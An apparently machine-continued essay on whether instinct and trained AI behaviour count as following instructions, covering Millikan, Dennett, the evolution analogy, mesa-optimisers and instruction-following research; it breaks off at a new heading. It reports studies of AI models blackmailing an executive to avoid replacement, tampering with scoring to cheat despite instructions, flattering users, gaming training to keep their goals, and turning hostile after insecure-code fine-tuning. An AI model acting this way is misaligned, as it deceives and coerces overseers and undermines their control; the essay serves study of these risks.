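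A genome is different from the stones because it exists partly as a result of what earlier copies of it did. The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a theory on this difference in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Leaving out some refinements, a trait has the proper function of doing something if:

1. it is a copy of earlier traits;
2. some of those earlier traits did that thing;
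3. their doing it helps to explain why the trait exists now.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped, not because they thumped, so pumping is the heart's proper function. A heart is therefore faulty if it can't pump, but not if it is merely silent. Lorenz had already explained functions in a similar way. He wrote that when a biologist says a cat has curved claws for catching mice, this means that catching mice caused such claws to evolve.

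Under this theory, behaviour can go wrong even though nobody ordered it. A goose's pulling movement exists because it returned eggs to her ancestors' nests. If she keeps pulling after the egg has gone, the movement doesn't perform its function. Frequent failure doesn't change the function. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few do.

New behaviour can have a function too. A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the angle and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the flowers. A dance may indicate a place where no bee has ever been. It is still a mistake if the flowers are somewhere else, because bees dance this way as a result of past dances that led other bees to nectar.

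The honeybee's waggle dance is probably the best case for an instruction without an instructor. It has a form that other bees respond to, it directs where they fly, and it can be wrong. Millikan thinks that such a signal both describes where the nectar is and directs the bees to go there. But the dancer need not intend anything, and no one invented the code. If the dance counts as an instruction, then an instruction needs a sender, but the sender need not intend to give it.

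It doesn't follow that all instinctive behaviour is instructed. The other bees respond to a signal, but the goose responds to an egg, which doesn't signal anything. Her pull has a function and can fail to perform it, but the same is true of her heart. If having a function meant following an order, her heart would be following one too.

Millikan's theory faces two well-known objections. One is that a goose will also retrieve other egg-like objects, so the function of the pull could be to retrieve egg-like objects, in which case it works perfectly when she brings in a wooden egg. Millikan would answer that the goose's ancestors left more offspring because they retrieved eggs, and that retrieving egg-like objects helped only when the objects were eggs. This seems the better description. But if almost every egg-like object near a nest was an egg, selection favoured both habits equally, so the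 history of selection may not determine which is the function, just as it did not for Sellars's patterns.

Another objection starts from an imagined case in which lightning assembles an exact copy of a goose from the mud of a swamp. The copy's heart would pump and the copy would roll eggs, but on Millikan's theory the heart would not yet have a proper function, because the copy has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this consequence, but many philosophers think that a heart that is keeping an animal alive must have a function whatever its history.

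Neither objection shows that anyone commands the goose. Even if Millikan is completely right, selection sets a standard for whether the pull works, so a goose with a faulty pull has not disobeyed anybody.

### Dennett's survival machine

Dennett applied similar reasoning to people in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He began with a drinks machine in the United States that accepts quarters. If it accepts a metal disc of the same size and weight, it has made a mistake. Now suppose the machine is moved to Panama, where its new owner chose it because it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a physically similar coin. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what counts as a mistake must depend on what people use it for.

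Most philosophers will accept this about a drinks machine but not about themselves. They think the machine gets its purposes from people, whose own purposes are original. Dennett meant his next example to undermine this contrast. In it, a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only in a refrigerated capsule. A fixed capsule might lose its power supply, so she builds a robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers for centuries, with nobody awake to help it.

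A woman who builds a robot to protect her while she sleeps can't foresee what it will face, so she has to design it to make its own plans. It may need to cooperate or compete with other robots protecting other sleepers. After a hundred years it might be pursuing projects she never imagined. Even so, anyone who thinks a machine's purposes derive from its builder must say that all the robot's purposes derive from her wish to survive.

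Dennett then pointed out that Richard Dawkins describes living things in the same way in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), as survival machines that natural selection built because they preserved their genes. Dennett argued that our purposes are therefore as derived as the robot's, and that if ours are real despite having come from selection, the robot's could be real too.

John Searle and others hold that human purposes are original. For Searle, the words on a shopping list mean something only because the person who wrote them meant something. The list's meaning is derived, and derived meaning has to come from a mind that has meaning of its own. Natural selection has no mind, so in his view it has no purposes for people to inherit. When biologists say that selection designed the eye for seeing, Searle thinks they are describing a mindless process as if it had aims.

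He also denies that nature sets functions. On his view, the heart causes blood to circulate, and people call this its function because they value survival. Here he disagrees with both Millikan and Dennett. His view is awkward because it seems that hearts could fail before anyone existed to value anything.

Searle is right that the two cases differ. The woman wanted the robot to protect her and could have complained if it didn't, but natural selection doesn't want anything from us. Dennett agrees that selection has no thoughts and represents no goals, so by "derive" he means something weaker than inheriting somebody's intention. In this weaker sense, our purposes do seem to derive from selection. Selection explains why we want food and company, but it does not follow that these wants belong to something else.

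People can also adopt aims that selection would never have favoured. A woman who becomes a nun, for example, gives up having children. So even if Dennett is right, his argument shows at most that a system can have purposes because of how it came to exist, whether it was designed or evolved. It does not show that people follow instructions from evolution.

### What it means to act on instinct

People who say that an animal acted on instinct usually mean that nobody taught it the action and that it did not foresee the result. Either claim can be wrong in a particular case, as Darwin's remark about a little judgement suggests, but neither is about whether the animal was following a command.

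Darwin noticed that young sheepdogs tend to run round a flock instead of straight at it, even without any experience of herding. A puppy that circles the ducks in a farmyard is acting on instinct, and nobody has told it to. Once the dog is trained, a shepherd can call one word to send it round the sheep in one direction and another to send it the other way. The trained dog is still using a movement it never had to learn, but it is also following an instruction.

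## How far the comparison with evolution fits trained systems

Shepherds chose which dogs to breed from, so somebody's wishes lie behind the sheepdog's circling, whereas nobody wished for the goose's pull. Turing hoped to produce intelligent machines in a way that resembled both. His plan was to write a simple program, which he called a child machine, and then teach it. He did not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, and he compared the search for one with evolution:

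| Searching for a child machine | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the child machine | Mutations |
| Judgement of the experimenter | Natural selection |

Turing hoped this search would be faster than evolution. He called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and thought an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations. If he can trace the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that will help.

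The table covers only half of Turing's plan. He divided the problem into the child machine's program and its education, and he compared only the program with hereditary material. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Many later writers have instead compared evolution with the training itself, and much of the dispute is about whether they were right to do so.

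### The argument from human evolution

The modern argument uses human beings as its main example:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants.
2. The people it produced pursue food, sex, status and much else, but few of them pursue reproduction as such.
3. So a process that selects for one result can produce drives towards other things that used to accompany it.
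4. Training also selects on outward performance.
5. So a trained system may acquire drives that nobody asked for.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, described the biological side of the comparison in 2007 in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest foods they needed. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but the taste is the same. Yudkowsky remarks that someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would eat a cookie only if they were starving. He compares the taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver, which won't reshape itself to fit a slotted screw because the tool has the shape its designer gave it but not the designer's goal of turning screws.

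LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* takes its title from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. It quotes a passage in which they explain that natural selection can't fit an individual's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. An animal has only the traits that worked for its ancestors.

Some of these traits are simple reactions, and others are drives that leave the animal to work out the details. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of a man who opens his fridge and eats a slice of Swiss cheese. Evolution gave him hunger, but he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by getting food from the fridge.

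*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applied this distinction to neural networks. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training code is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. The weights it finds might make the network an optimiser too, with its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser.

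In this comparison, evolution corresponds to the training code and the human brain to the mesa-optimiser. Plants only carry out responses that selection favoured. People also plan, so they can do things that selection never tested, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. A mesa-optimiser's objective would be a strange case for the claim that machines do only what they are told. It would be explicit in Dennett's sense, since the network would read it and act on it, but nobody would have written it.

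Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy with evolution to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen. That is enough for step 5, which is only the claim that a trained system may acquire unwanted drives.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached a much stronger conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which describes AI as grown, not crafted. They think a superintelligent AI produced this way would probably pursue something pointless by our standards and that human extinction would be a side effect. Their online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares training to the evolution of squirrels. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before they could plan for them, so selection favoured a compulsion to hoard nuts rather than a plan to survive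 the winter and have young in spring. Yudkowsky and Soares think training likewise strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves the score.

"Grown, not crafted" fairly describes how a model gets its weights, but it doesn't establish how far the result will differ from what the grower wanted. A gardener who grows roses from cuttings knows quite well what will come up. To show that the result will probably differ disastrously, Yudkowsky and Soares need evidence about what usually happens, and human evolution is only one case.

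Their example from current AI is flattery. Developers often reinforced replies that users liked, and some models came to flatter even users who were losing touch with reality. This is good evidence that training can produce a tendency nobody requested. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with contraception, because flattery earned high scores throughout training, while contraception does badly by the standard of natural selection. Flattery is closer to the way Sims's creatures fell over, which his scoring favoured.

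*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, still uses the argument, with contraception and the taste for sweet food as its examples. It adds that a model that has its own objective and understands that it is in training might behave well to prevent the training from changing that objective. No squirrel or early human could have done that, so this concern does not come from the comparison with evolution.

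### Whether evolution had an objective

Step 1 makes reproduction sound like an objective that somebody set. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that people are confused about what evolution's loss function would be, if it had one. "Gene" can mean a unit of heredity or a stretch of DNA, and only the first is relevant to selection. Making a billion copies of a woman's DNA in test tubes does not make her fitter in the biologist's sense, because nobody has inherited anything from her.

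A commenter on the same post replies that it doesn't matter whether evolution has goals, since gradient descent has none either and merely performs the optimisation. That seems right for step 3, which requires only that some effects of a trait helped it to spread and others didn't. Millikan's theory of functions requires no more than that. But a developer can read the loss function, whereas a biologist has to work out afterwards what selection favoured. Even if reproduction is the right standard, our ancestors' drives have not served it badly so far, since there are more than eight billion people. The argument, though, is about what people want and what they may do as their technology improves.

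### How similar the two processes are

Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, thinks natural selection and gradient descent are basically the same process. In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore describes both as local searches that keep moving towards something slightly better.

A small calculation shows what is right about this. In the earlier example of a gradient step, a network had one weight of 0.5 and a loss of 2, and the loss fell at a rate of 4 for each unit the weight rose. Now imagine a population of such networks, half with a weight of 0.4 and half with 0.6. Let fitness be 10 minus the loss, and let each network leave copies in proportion to its fitness. The networks at 0.4 have a loss of 2.42 and a fitness of 7.58. Those at 0.6 have a loss of 1.62 and a fitness of 8.38. The average weight in the next generation is:

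(0.4 × 7.58 + 0.6 × 8.38) ÷ (7.58 + 8.38) ≈ 0.505

When mutations are small and equally likely in both directions, the average moves by roughly this amount:

variance of the mutations × slope of the fitness ÷ average fitness

Here that is 0.01 × 4 ÷ 8, or 0.005. A gradient step also moves the weight by a small multiple of the slope, so in this simple case selection and gradient descent move the weight in the same direction.

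Gradient descent is much more efficient than random mutation when a network has many weights. A gradient step uses a separate slope for each weight, whereas a mutant network has many weights changed at once, and its score reflects only their combined effect. In Turing's terms, computing the gradient is a way of tracing the cause of a weakness, although the experimenter doesn't have to understand that cause.

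But the calculation shows only how a number changes, not what it controls. A weight helps determine what a network does, whereas a gene usually affects behaviour through years of growth and learning. The most important objection to the argument from evolution is about this difference.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the comparison in 2023 in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He likens the human genome to an AI system's training code, because both determine how learning will work, and the connections between brain cells to the weights, because both store what has been learned. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, whereas evolution changes the genome, which does not carry the knowledge and values that one generation acquires. Children have to learn these again, partly from their parents.

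Pope applies this to ice cream. Ancestors who ate sugar, salt and fat had more children, so people inherited brain circuits that respond to such food as a reward. When a modern child eats ice cream, these circuits respond and the child becomes more likely to seek it out. Yudkowsky treats this as a preference that went wrong when the environment changed. In Pope's account, ancient hunters and modern children each learned their preferences from scratch in their own environment, so nobody learned to want gazelle meat and then switched to ice cream.

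Suppose a company trains one network on Italian recipes, then trains a new one on Mexican recipes. It would be unsurprising if the second network suggested tacos, but this wouldn't show how the first would behave in Mexico. People usually want to know whether an AI system that behaved well in training will keep behaving well afterwards, which is like asking how the first network would behave in Mexico.

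He also thinks evolution never had much chance of making people care about their genes. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not connect the brain's rewards to it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can influence only the shape of its fuselage at take-off and don't know where the airport is. A language model, by contrast, will presumably learn a concept of human values during training.

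Pope concludes that we can learn roughly nothing from evolution about how hard it is to give AI good values. He takes the ice cream example as a reason not to reward an AI system for bad behaviour. He admits this may be difficult, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact details they don't know.

Pope's account of human learning is hard to dispute. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly produces an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. Turing likewise grouped hereditary material with the system that does the learning. Even Yudkowsky's 2007 essay describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes an animal want more of what it has just eaten. Pope and Yudkowsky largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about its implications.

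The objection is much weaker for instincts. Pope allows that the genome sets up some behaviour directly, such as pulling back from a hot stove. The goose's egg-rolling seems similar, whatever her body needs to develop it. A goose that rolls in a wooden egg is a single system responding to a new object, much as the CoinRun network was when it ran past the coin. In this respect, she is a better comparison for a trained network than people who use contraception. She is less useful to Yudkowsky and Soares, because rolling a wooden egg is very different from planning how to get what one wants despite human opposition.

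Evolutionary experiments can fall on either side of Pope's distinction, so it also doesn't separate evolution from gradient descent as methods. A researcher who evolves a robot's controller selects the robot's behaviour fairly directly. If she instead evolves a learning rule and discards everything each robot learns, her experiment is much more like human evolution.

### What defenders of the comparison reply

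Pope extended his objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the sudden growth of human abilities had causes specific to evolution. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that he goes too far, because fully explaining one development in human history doesn't mean that nobody should cite evolution as evidence for anything. By that standard we would have to throw out most arguments from past cases, since the details always differ. This is a good reply to the claim that evolution tells us "roughly nothing". But we should give a case less weight when we know that a difference affects the result, and Pope has identified such a difference.

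Another defence appears in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir says he cites human evolution because it is our only example of an outer optimisation process that produced a general intelligence inside it. If there really were no other example, relying on this one would be reasonable despite its faults.

A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests comparing training with how the brain's reward circuits shape a person's learned values, rather than with evolution. This is closer to how developers train language models, since both involve prediction, reward and a great deal of language. The lesson is also less bleak, because many people grow up to be kind. But a boy may find that bullying feels good, and his parents can't switch off that reward. The comment adds that experiments on language models would be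 better evidence than either analogy.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, attacked the 2025 book on similar grounds, complaining that it relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. According to *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they read the book as arguing that nobody could have predicted ice cream or the peacock's tail, and that nobody will be able to predict what a powerful AI wants.

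This is a fair criticism of the analogy as a proof. But researchers can test the more modest claim that a system may pursue something that merely accompanied its rewards, and Langosco and colleagues did so by moving a coin. Nobody can yet run the corresponding test on a system much more intelligent than people, so the prediction of extinction is hard to refute for now. That doesn't show the prediction is false.

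### Breeding for temperament

In 2022 Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that animal breeding is a better comparison for training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thought that if humans were carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction, they would quite likely stay that way across the present range of human ability. He accepted that the method might eventually fail, but perhaps only at abilities far beyond ours.

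*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* develops this as a reply to the 2025 book. Breeders choose an animal's surroundings as well as its mate, just as developers choose a model's texts and tasks. It makes little sense to blame dogs for not maximising their descendants in every environment, since people selected them for their behaviour around people. By that standard dogs have turned out fairly well, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

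The essay argues that training should do even better than dog breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight. Dogs also have no inborn concept of what people want from a companion, while a language model can describe it in detail. But as the essay acknowledges, understanding what people want is different from wanting to provide it; a fraudster, for example, may understand his victim's wishes very well.

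Breeders also get traits they didn't ask for. They bred pugs for flat faces, and many pugs have trouble breathing. Similarly, deer see orange poorly, so natural selection could hide tigers from deer while leaving them bright orange to human eyes. Defenders of the 2025 book use such cases to argue that selection controls only what it tests. They add that a breeder starts with an animal he already knows, while a developer starts with a network of random weights.

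Both points have some merit. Breeders can see that a pug is struggling to breathe and can choose to breed from dogs with longer noses, while a developer may not know which of a model's features to look at. However, a language model has already learned from human writing before developers train it to be polite, so they already know something about what they are working with.

The friendliness of dogs might not be enough in a more powerful creature. The same essay imagines superintelligent dogs that replace people with better owners, who love them more and play with them all day. The dogs would still have the drives people bred into them, but the result could be terrible for people.

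### Intentions have to reach the system

Unlike evolution, developers have goals for a model, and they can stop training it when it doesn't meet them. But those goals affect the model only through what developers do, so good intentions won't help if developers can't tell good behaviour from bad.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI systems copy themselves and helping people reduces the number of copies a system makes. Selection can favour helpful systems if people direct their rewards accurately. Suppose that helping reduces a system's copies by 1 and a reward adds 5. If every helpful system gets the reward and no unhelpful one does, helpful systems gain 4 copies and the others gain none. If people are worse judges and reward 60% of helpful systems and 45% of unhelpful ones, the helpful systems gain 2 copies on average and the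 unhelpful ones 2.25. Selection then favours the unhelpful systems, even though people still reward helpful ones more often.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated populations of models, most of which ended up with deceptive models that scored highly but had little true value. No single remedy prevented this without a large loss in performance, but better evaluators combined with tests that changed in response to the models did prevent it. Both results depend on the assumptions built into them, so they don't show how often real developers will be fooled. They do show that developers' intentions distinguish training from natural selection only when developers can reliably check whether models fulfil them.

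### Four ways to produce behaviour

The chance to check and correct varies a good deal among the processes that people compare:

| Process | Does anyone intend a result? | What carries the information? | What does the process favour? | Can anyone correct it midway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | Mainly genes | Traits that lead to more descendants | No, though selection may change with the environment |
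| Animal breeding | Yes, the breeder | Mainly genes | Animals that the breeder chooses and that can reproduce | Yes, by choosing different parents in the next generation |
| Evolutionary search | Usually, the researcher | Code, numbers or circuit settings | Candidates with high scores | Yes, by changing the score or the candidates |
| Gradient training | Yes, the developers | Weights | Changes to the weights that improve the objective | Yes, by changing the data or objective, or by training further |

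Some digital organisms compete without a fitness function. Gradient training differs from evolution because it normally has no population. It changes a single network step by step rather than eliminating competing networks.

All of Darwin's description of instinct can apply to animals that natural selection produced, which are the original case. Most of it also applies to bred animals.

The sheepdog puppy's case differs because its breeder wanted dogs that circle, so his aims as well as the dog's ancestry can supply a standard for its behaviour. A puppy that runs straight at the flock disappoints the breeder without disobeying him.

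Sims's falling creatures are a similar case. They did not learn to fall during their ten-second tests, but Sims could change how they were scored when he disliked the result, so the process was closer to dog breeding than to natural selection.

The comparison is weakest for gradient training, because a trained network has had a great deal of practice. Insofar as its behaviour resembles an animal's, it is often closer to a habit than to an instinct. Like an instinct, a habit can exist because it succeeded in the past, and it can misfire when conditions change, as the goose's pull does. The CoinRun network's running is an example, and the network, like the goose, had no information about what anyone wanted. A language model may be different, because it can read about its own training and users can instruct it in words.

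## Instructions in plain language given to a trained model

When a user types "Translate this letter into French" and a language model does so, it seems clear that the model did what it was told. But models also do things that nobody asked for, and sometimes things that their instructions rule out, so the old claim that machines do only what they are told needs testing again here.

### How a model learns to obey

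Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. At that stage it tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Given "Write a letter declining a wedding invitation", it may add "Write a letter accepting a job", because such sentences often occur in lists of exercises. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes the further training that changes this:

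1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the training code makes those answers more probable.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many requests, people rank them, and a second network learns to score answers as people would.
3. The model answers more requests, the second network scores its answers, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

In step 2, if the second network gives two answers the scores *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer the answer with score *a* with this probability:

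1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

If two answers score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. If the person prefers the second, the training code moves the two scores closer together. People usually prefer answers that follow the request, so obedience scores well, but so does anything else they like, including flattery.

Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers now also evaluate answers with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and with other models.

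A model that has only been pretrained may completely ignore an instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, asked one such model, Qwen 2, for code that would pass a visible test and fail on everything else. None of their wordings produced such code, probably because the model had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

So an instruction affects a model only because of how training has already shaped it, as with the threshold unit whose third input selected AND or OR. Obedience that depends on training can still be real. Ruth, the benefits clerk, also had to learn to follow regulations. But a learned disposition to obey can fail in some cases, and it competes with any other dispositions the same training produced.

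### Documents that describe how a model should behave

Some developers write down how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. It ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules override those of a company that builds a product on the model, and the company's rules override the user's. Text that the model comes across, on a web page for example, has no authority by itself. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone make biological weapons, but mostly it gives reasons and leaves Claude to use its judgement.

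A finished model does not normally have the whole document in its input when it answers. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI described in 2024, a model receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out how they apply before it answers. Another model, which also has the rules, filters out poor answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers without the rules, so it learns to answer as if it had them. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write training examples and rank possible replies.

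The rules are therefore explicit to the system that prepares the training examples, just as the labels for AND were explicit to the training code, but they may not be explicit to the finished model. However, a model can learn a rule's wording well enough to write it out while reasoning, which makes the rule temporarily explicit, like the carried digit in a written sum.

These documents specify behaviour by setting a standard for it, which a collection of web pages can't do. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made it flatter users. OpenAI's published Model Spec already included an instruction not to do this, so the update failed to meet the company's own standard. No such standard covered the fifty image networks when they were given pixelated pictures.

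However, a document doesn't specify everything a model should do. If a woman asks whether she should leave her husband, a model could give many different answers that all show good judgement. Even when a developer has specified a behaviour, whether the model produces it depends on the training examples and on how the model generalises from them.

### Removing the instruction

One way to find out whether an instruction is responsible for a behaviour is to remove or change the instruction and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, Elena, who runs a hotel, might give a model three instructions for answering guests' emails. She could test each instruction by having the model answer the same hundred emails with and without it.

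| Instruction | Replies with the instruction | Replies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in French | 100 in French | 0 in French |
| Be polite | 100 polite | 100 polite |
| Don't mention the building work | 30 mention it | 5 mention it |

The model replies in French because Elena told it to. If she changes "French" to "German", the replies should change too. The model's politeness conforms to an instruction but doesn't depend on it, because training had already made the model polite. The instruction about the building work has the wrong effect, because it puts the subject into the prompt and more of the replies then mention it.

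A model therefore follows an instruction only if its behaviour depends on the instruction and changes in the way the instruction requires. Elena should repeat the test with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, since models can react to any change in the prompt. She should also ask for rude replies. If she gets them, the model can follow instructions about manners, even though deleting "be polite" made no difference.

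### The dispute over the blackmail tests

Sceptics often say that alarming behaviour in AI tests comes from the prompt. *Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) reported tests of sixteen models from several companies. In the best-known test, a model handled email for a fictional company and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had different aims. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

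The sceptics have a good case, because the researchers wrote the emails and nearly every detail in them points towards blackmail. A model trained on a great deal of fiction may simply be continuing the story. Anthropic itself acknowledged that putting so many important facts side by side might have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on the wall has to go off. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that research on scheming by AI risked repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when researchers credited apes with language based on striking anecdotes and poorly controlled studies.

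When Anthropic's researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over aims from the prompt, the blackmail almost disappeared. When they added instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage, the blackmail rate in one version fell from 96% to 37%, so the model responded to the prohibition but still often broke it.

The prompt produced the blackmail only in the sense that it described a situation in which the model resorted to it. It didn't ask the model to blackmail anyone. Similarly, a bank that leaves a cashier alone with an open safe gives him an opportunity to steal but hasn't told him to do so.

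The sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt how often this would happen elsewhere. The 96% figure comes from a situation that the researchers designed to bring out such behaviour, and Anthropic said it knew of no case in real use. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55% of the runs where it had written that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those where it had written that it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only telling a story, but it is not decisive, because the researchers did not control what the model believed and its written reasoning may not show why it acted.

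### Models that cheat after being told not to

The same month, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported on models that cheated at programming and research tasks. For example, a model asked to make a program faster might tamper with the timer instead. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of tasks and in under 1% on another, larger set. In the first set, the model could generally see how METR would score it.

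METR then asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. METR also added instructions not to cheat to a task where o3 often cheated, but they made little difference. So the model could apparently tell what the user wanted, but an instruction not to cheat did not control what it did.

METR had also told o3 to get a good score, but this didn't really conflict with its other instruction, as a defender of the old claim might argue in order to say that o3 obeyed one of the two. If Daniel's coach tells him to run a marathon as fast as he can and not to take a taxi, and Daniel takes a taxi, nobody would say that he followed the more important half of his instructions. If o3 put the score first, it was pursuing a high score despite its instructions, and training by reward could well produce a model that does this.

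### Insecure code and harmful answers

Training examples can also contain instructions, and removing them can change how the trained model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. For example, it recommended dangerous things to a bored user and said that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

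Nobody had asked for this at any stage. The training examples contained no opinions about people, and the test questions did not invite hostile replies.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said he needed insecure code for a class on security. This change mostly eliminated the broad misbehaviour on other subjects, even though the model had learned to produce the same code.

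Researchers have since found the effect with other kinds of data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training GPT-4o on wrong advice in a narrow field, such as car maintenance, made it misbehave more widely, while training on correct advice did not. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the effect of the insecure code. The generalisation can also be harmless. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), models trained on facts from a particular century then reason as if they lived in it, even about other topics.

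The result is less general than it first seemed. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in two widely used model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, only the versions built for programming show it after training on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate the finding on twelve open-weight models, in which only two misbehaved consistently across different seeds. It also cites a study in which the classroom version still left a model significantly worse than before, so the innocent request may reduce the effect without removing it.

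Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misbehaviour but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little good data quickly makes such models behave again. When Rao and colleagues controlled for reply length, most of that apparent recovery vanished. This is also a reason to be careful with the figure of 200 examples.

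Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as misalignment. A model trained on risky financial advice will probably give a risky answer to "How do I make a quick buck?", but that is what it was trained to do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes counting only misbehaviour that further training has increased, that lies outside the subject of the training, and that doesn't merely reflect a loss of ability. It adds that two models can misbehave equally often but in entirely different ways.

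### Asking for bad behaviour during training

If an innocent request in the training examples changes what a model learns, a deliberately bad one might too. Two groups tested this in October 2025 and called the method inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" added to every example. When they tested this version without the added sentence, it answered in English, though often still in capitals.

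The researchers did the same with the insecure code. Each version below put a different instruction before the same code, and they left the instruction out when they tested the model.

| Instruction during training | Did it prevent most of the broad misbehaviour? |
|---|---|
| You are malicious and evil | Yes |
| Your code often has a subtle error, but otherwise you are helpful and honest | Yes |
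| You write code and notice that users often ask for it, and otherwise you are helpful and honest | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No |

The last two rows are the irrelevant sentences that Elena's test needed. They show that the instruction has to describe the bad behaviour, since adding irrelevant text isn't enough. The models still wrote insecure code, so the instruction changed how widely they generalised from the examples without stopping them from learning the task.

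Tan and colleagues suggest that training has less to change when an instruction already makes the bad behaviour likely. The loss for an answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. If a model would answer in Spanish only 1% of the time, the loss for a Spanish answer is 4.6, and training has to change the weights a good deal. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 95%, the loss is 0.05, so the weights need to change very little and the model is less likely to learn to speak Spanish in general.

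Results from Wichers and colleagues mostly fit this explanation. They trained models on several kinds of flawed example, including code that passes only the visible test, and asked for the flaw in each training request. The models then showed less of the flaw when nobody asked for it. Instructions that drew out more of the flaw before training also tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 where they could measure this. But the explanation is probably incomplete, because the method also worked on Qwen 2, which had ignored the instructions before training. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), too, the instructions often failed to draw out the behaviour they named, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.

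Small differences in wording can also matter a lot. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it agreed with users who were always right. Telling it to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct helped stop it from agreeing with users who were wrong. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. The behaviour has not gone away completely, since Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other prompts.

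In these experiments, a model told to be evil throughout its training behaves better afterwards than one trained on the same code without that instruction. The instruction clearly affects the finished model, but the finished model isn't following it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a machine either obeys or disobeys an instruction.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

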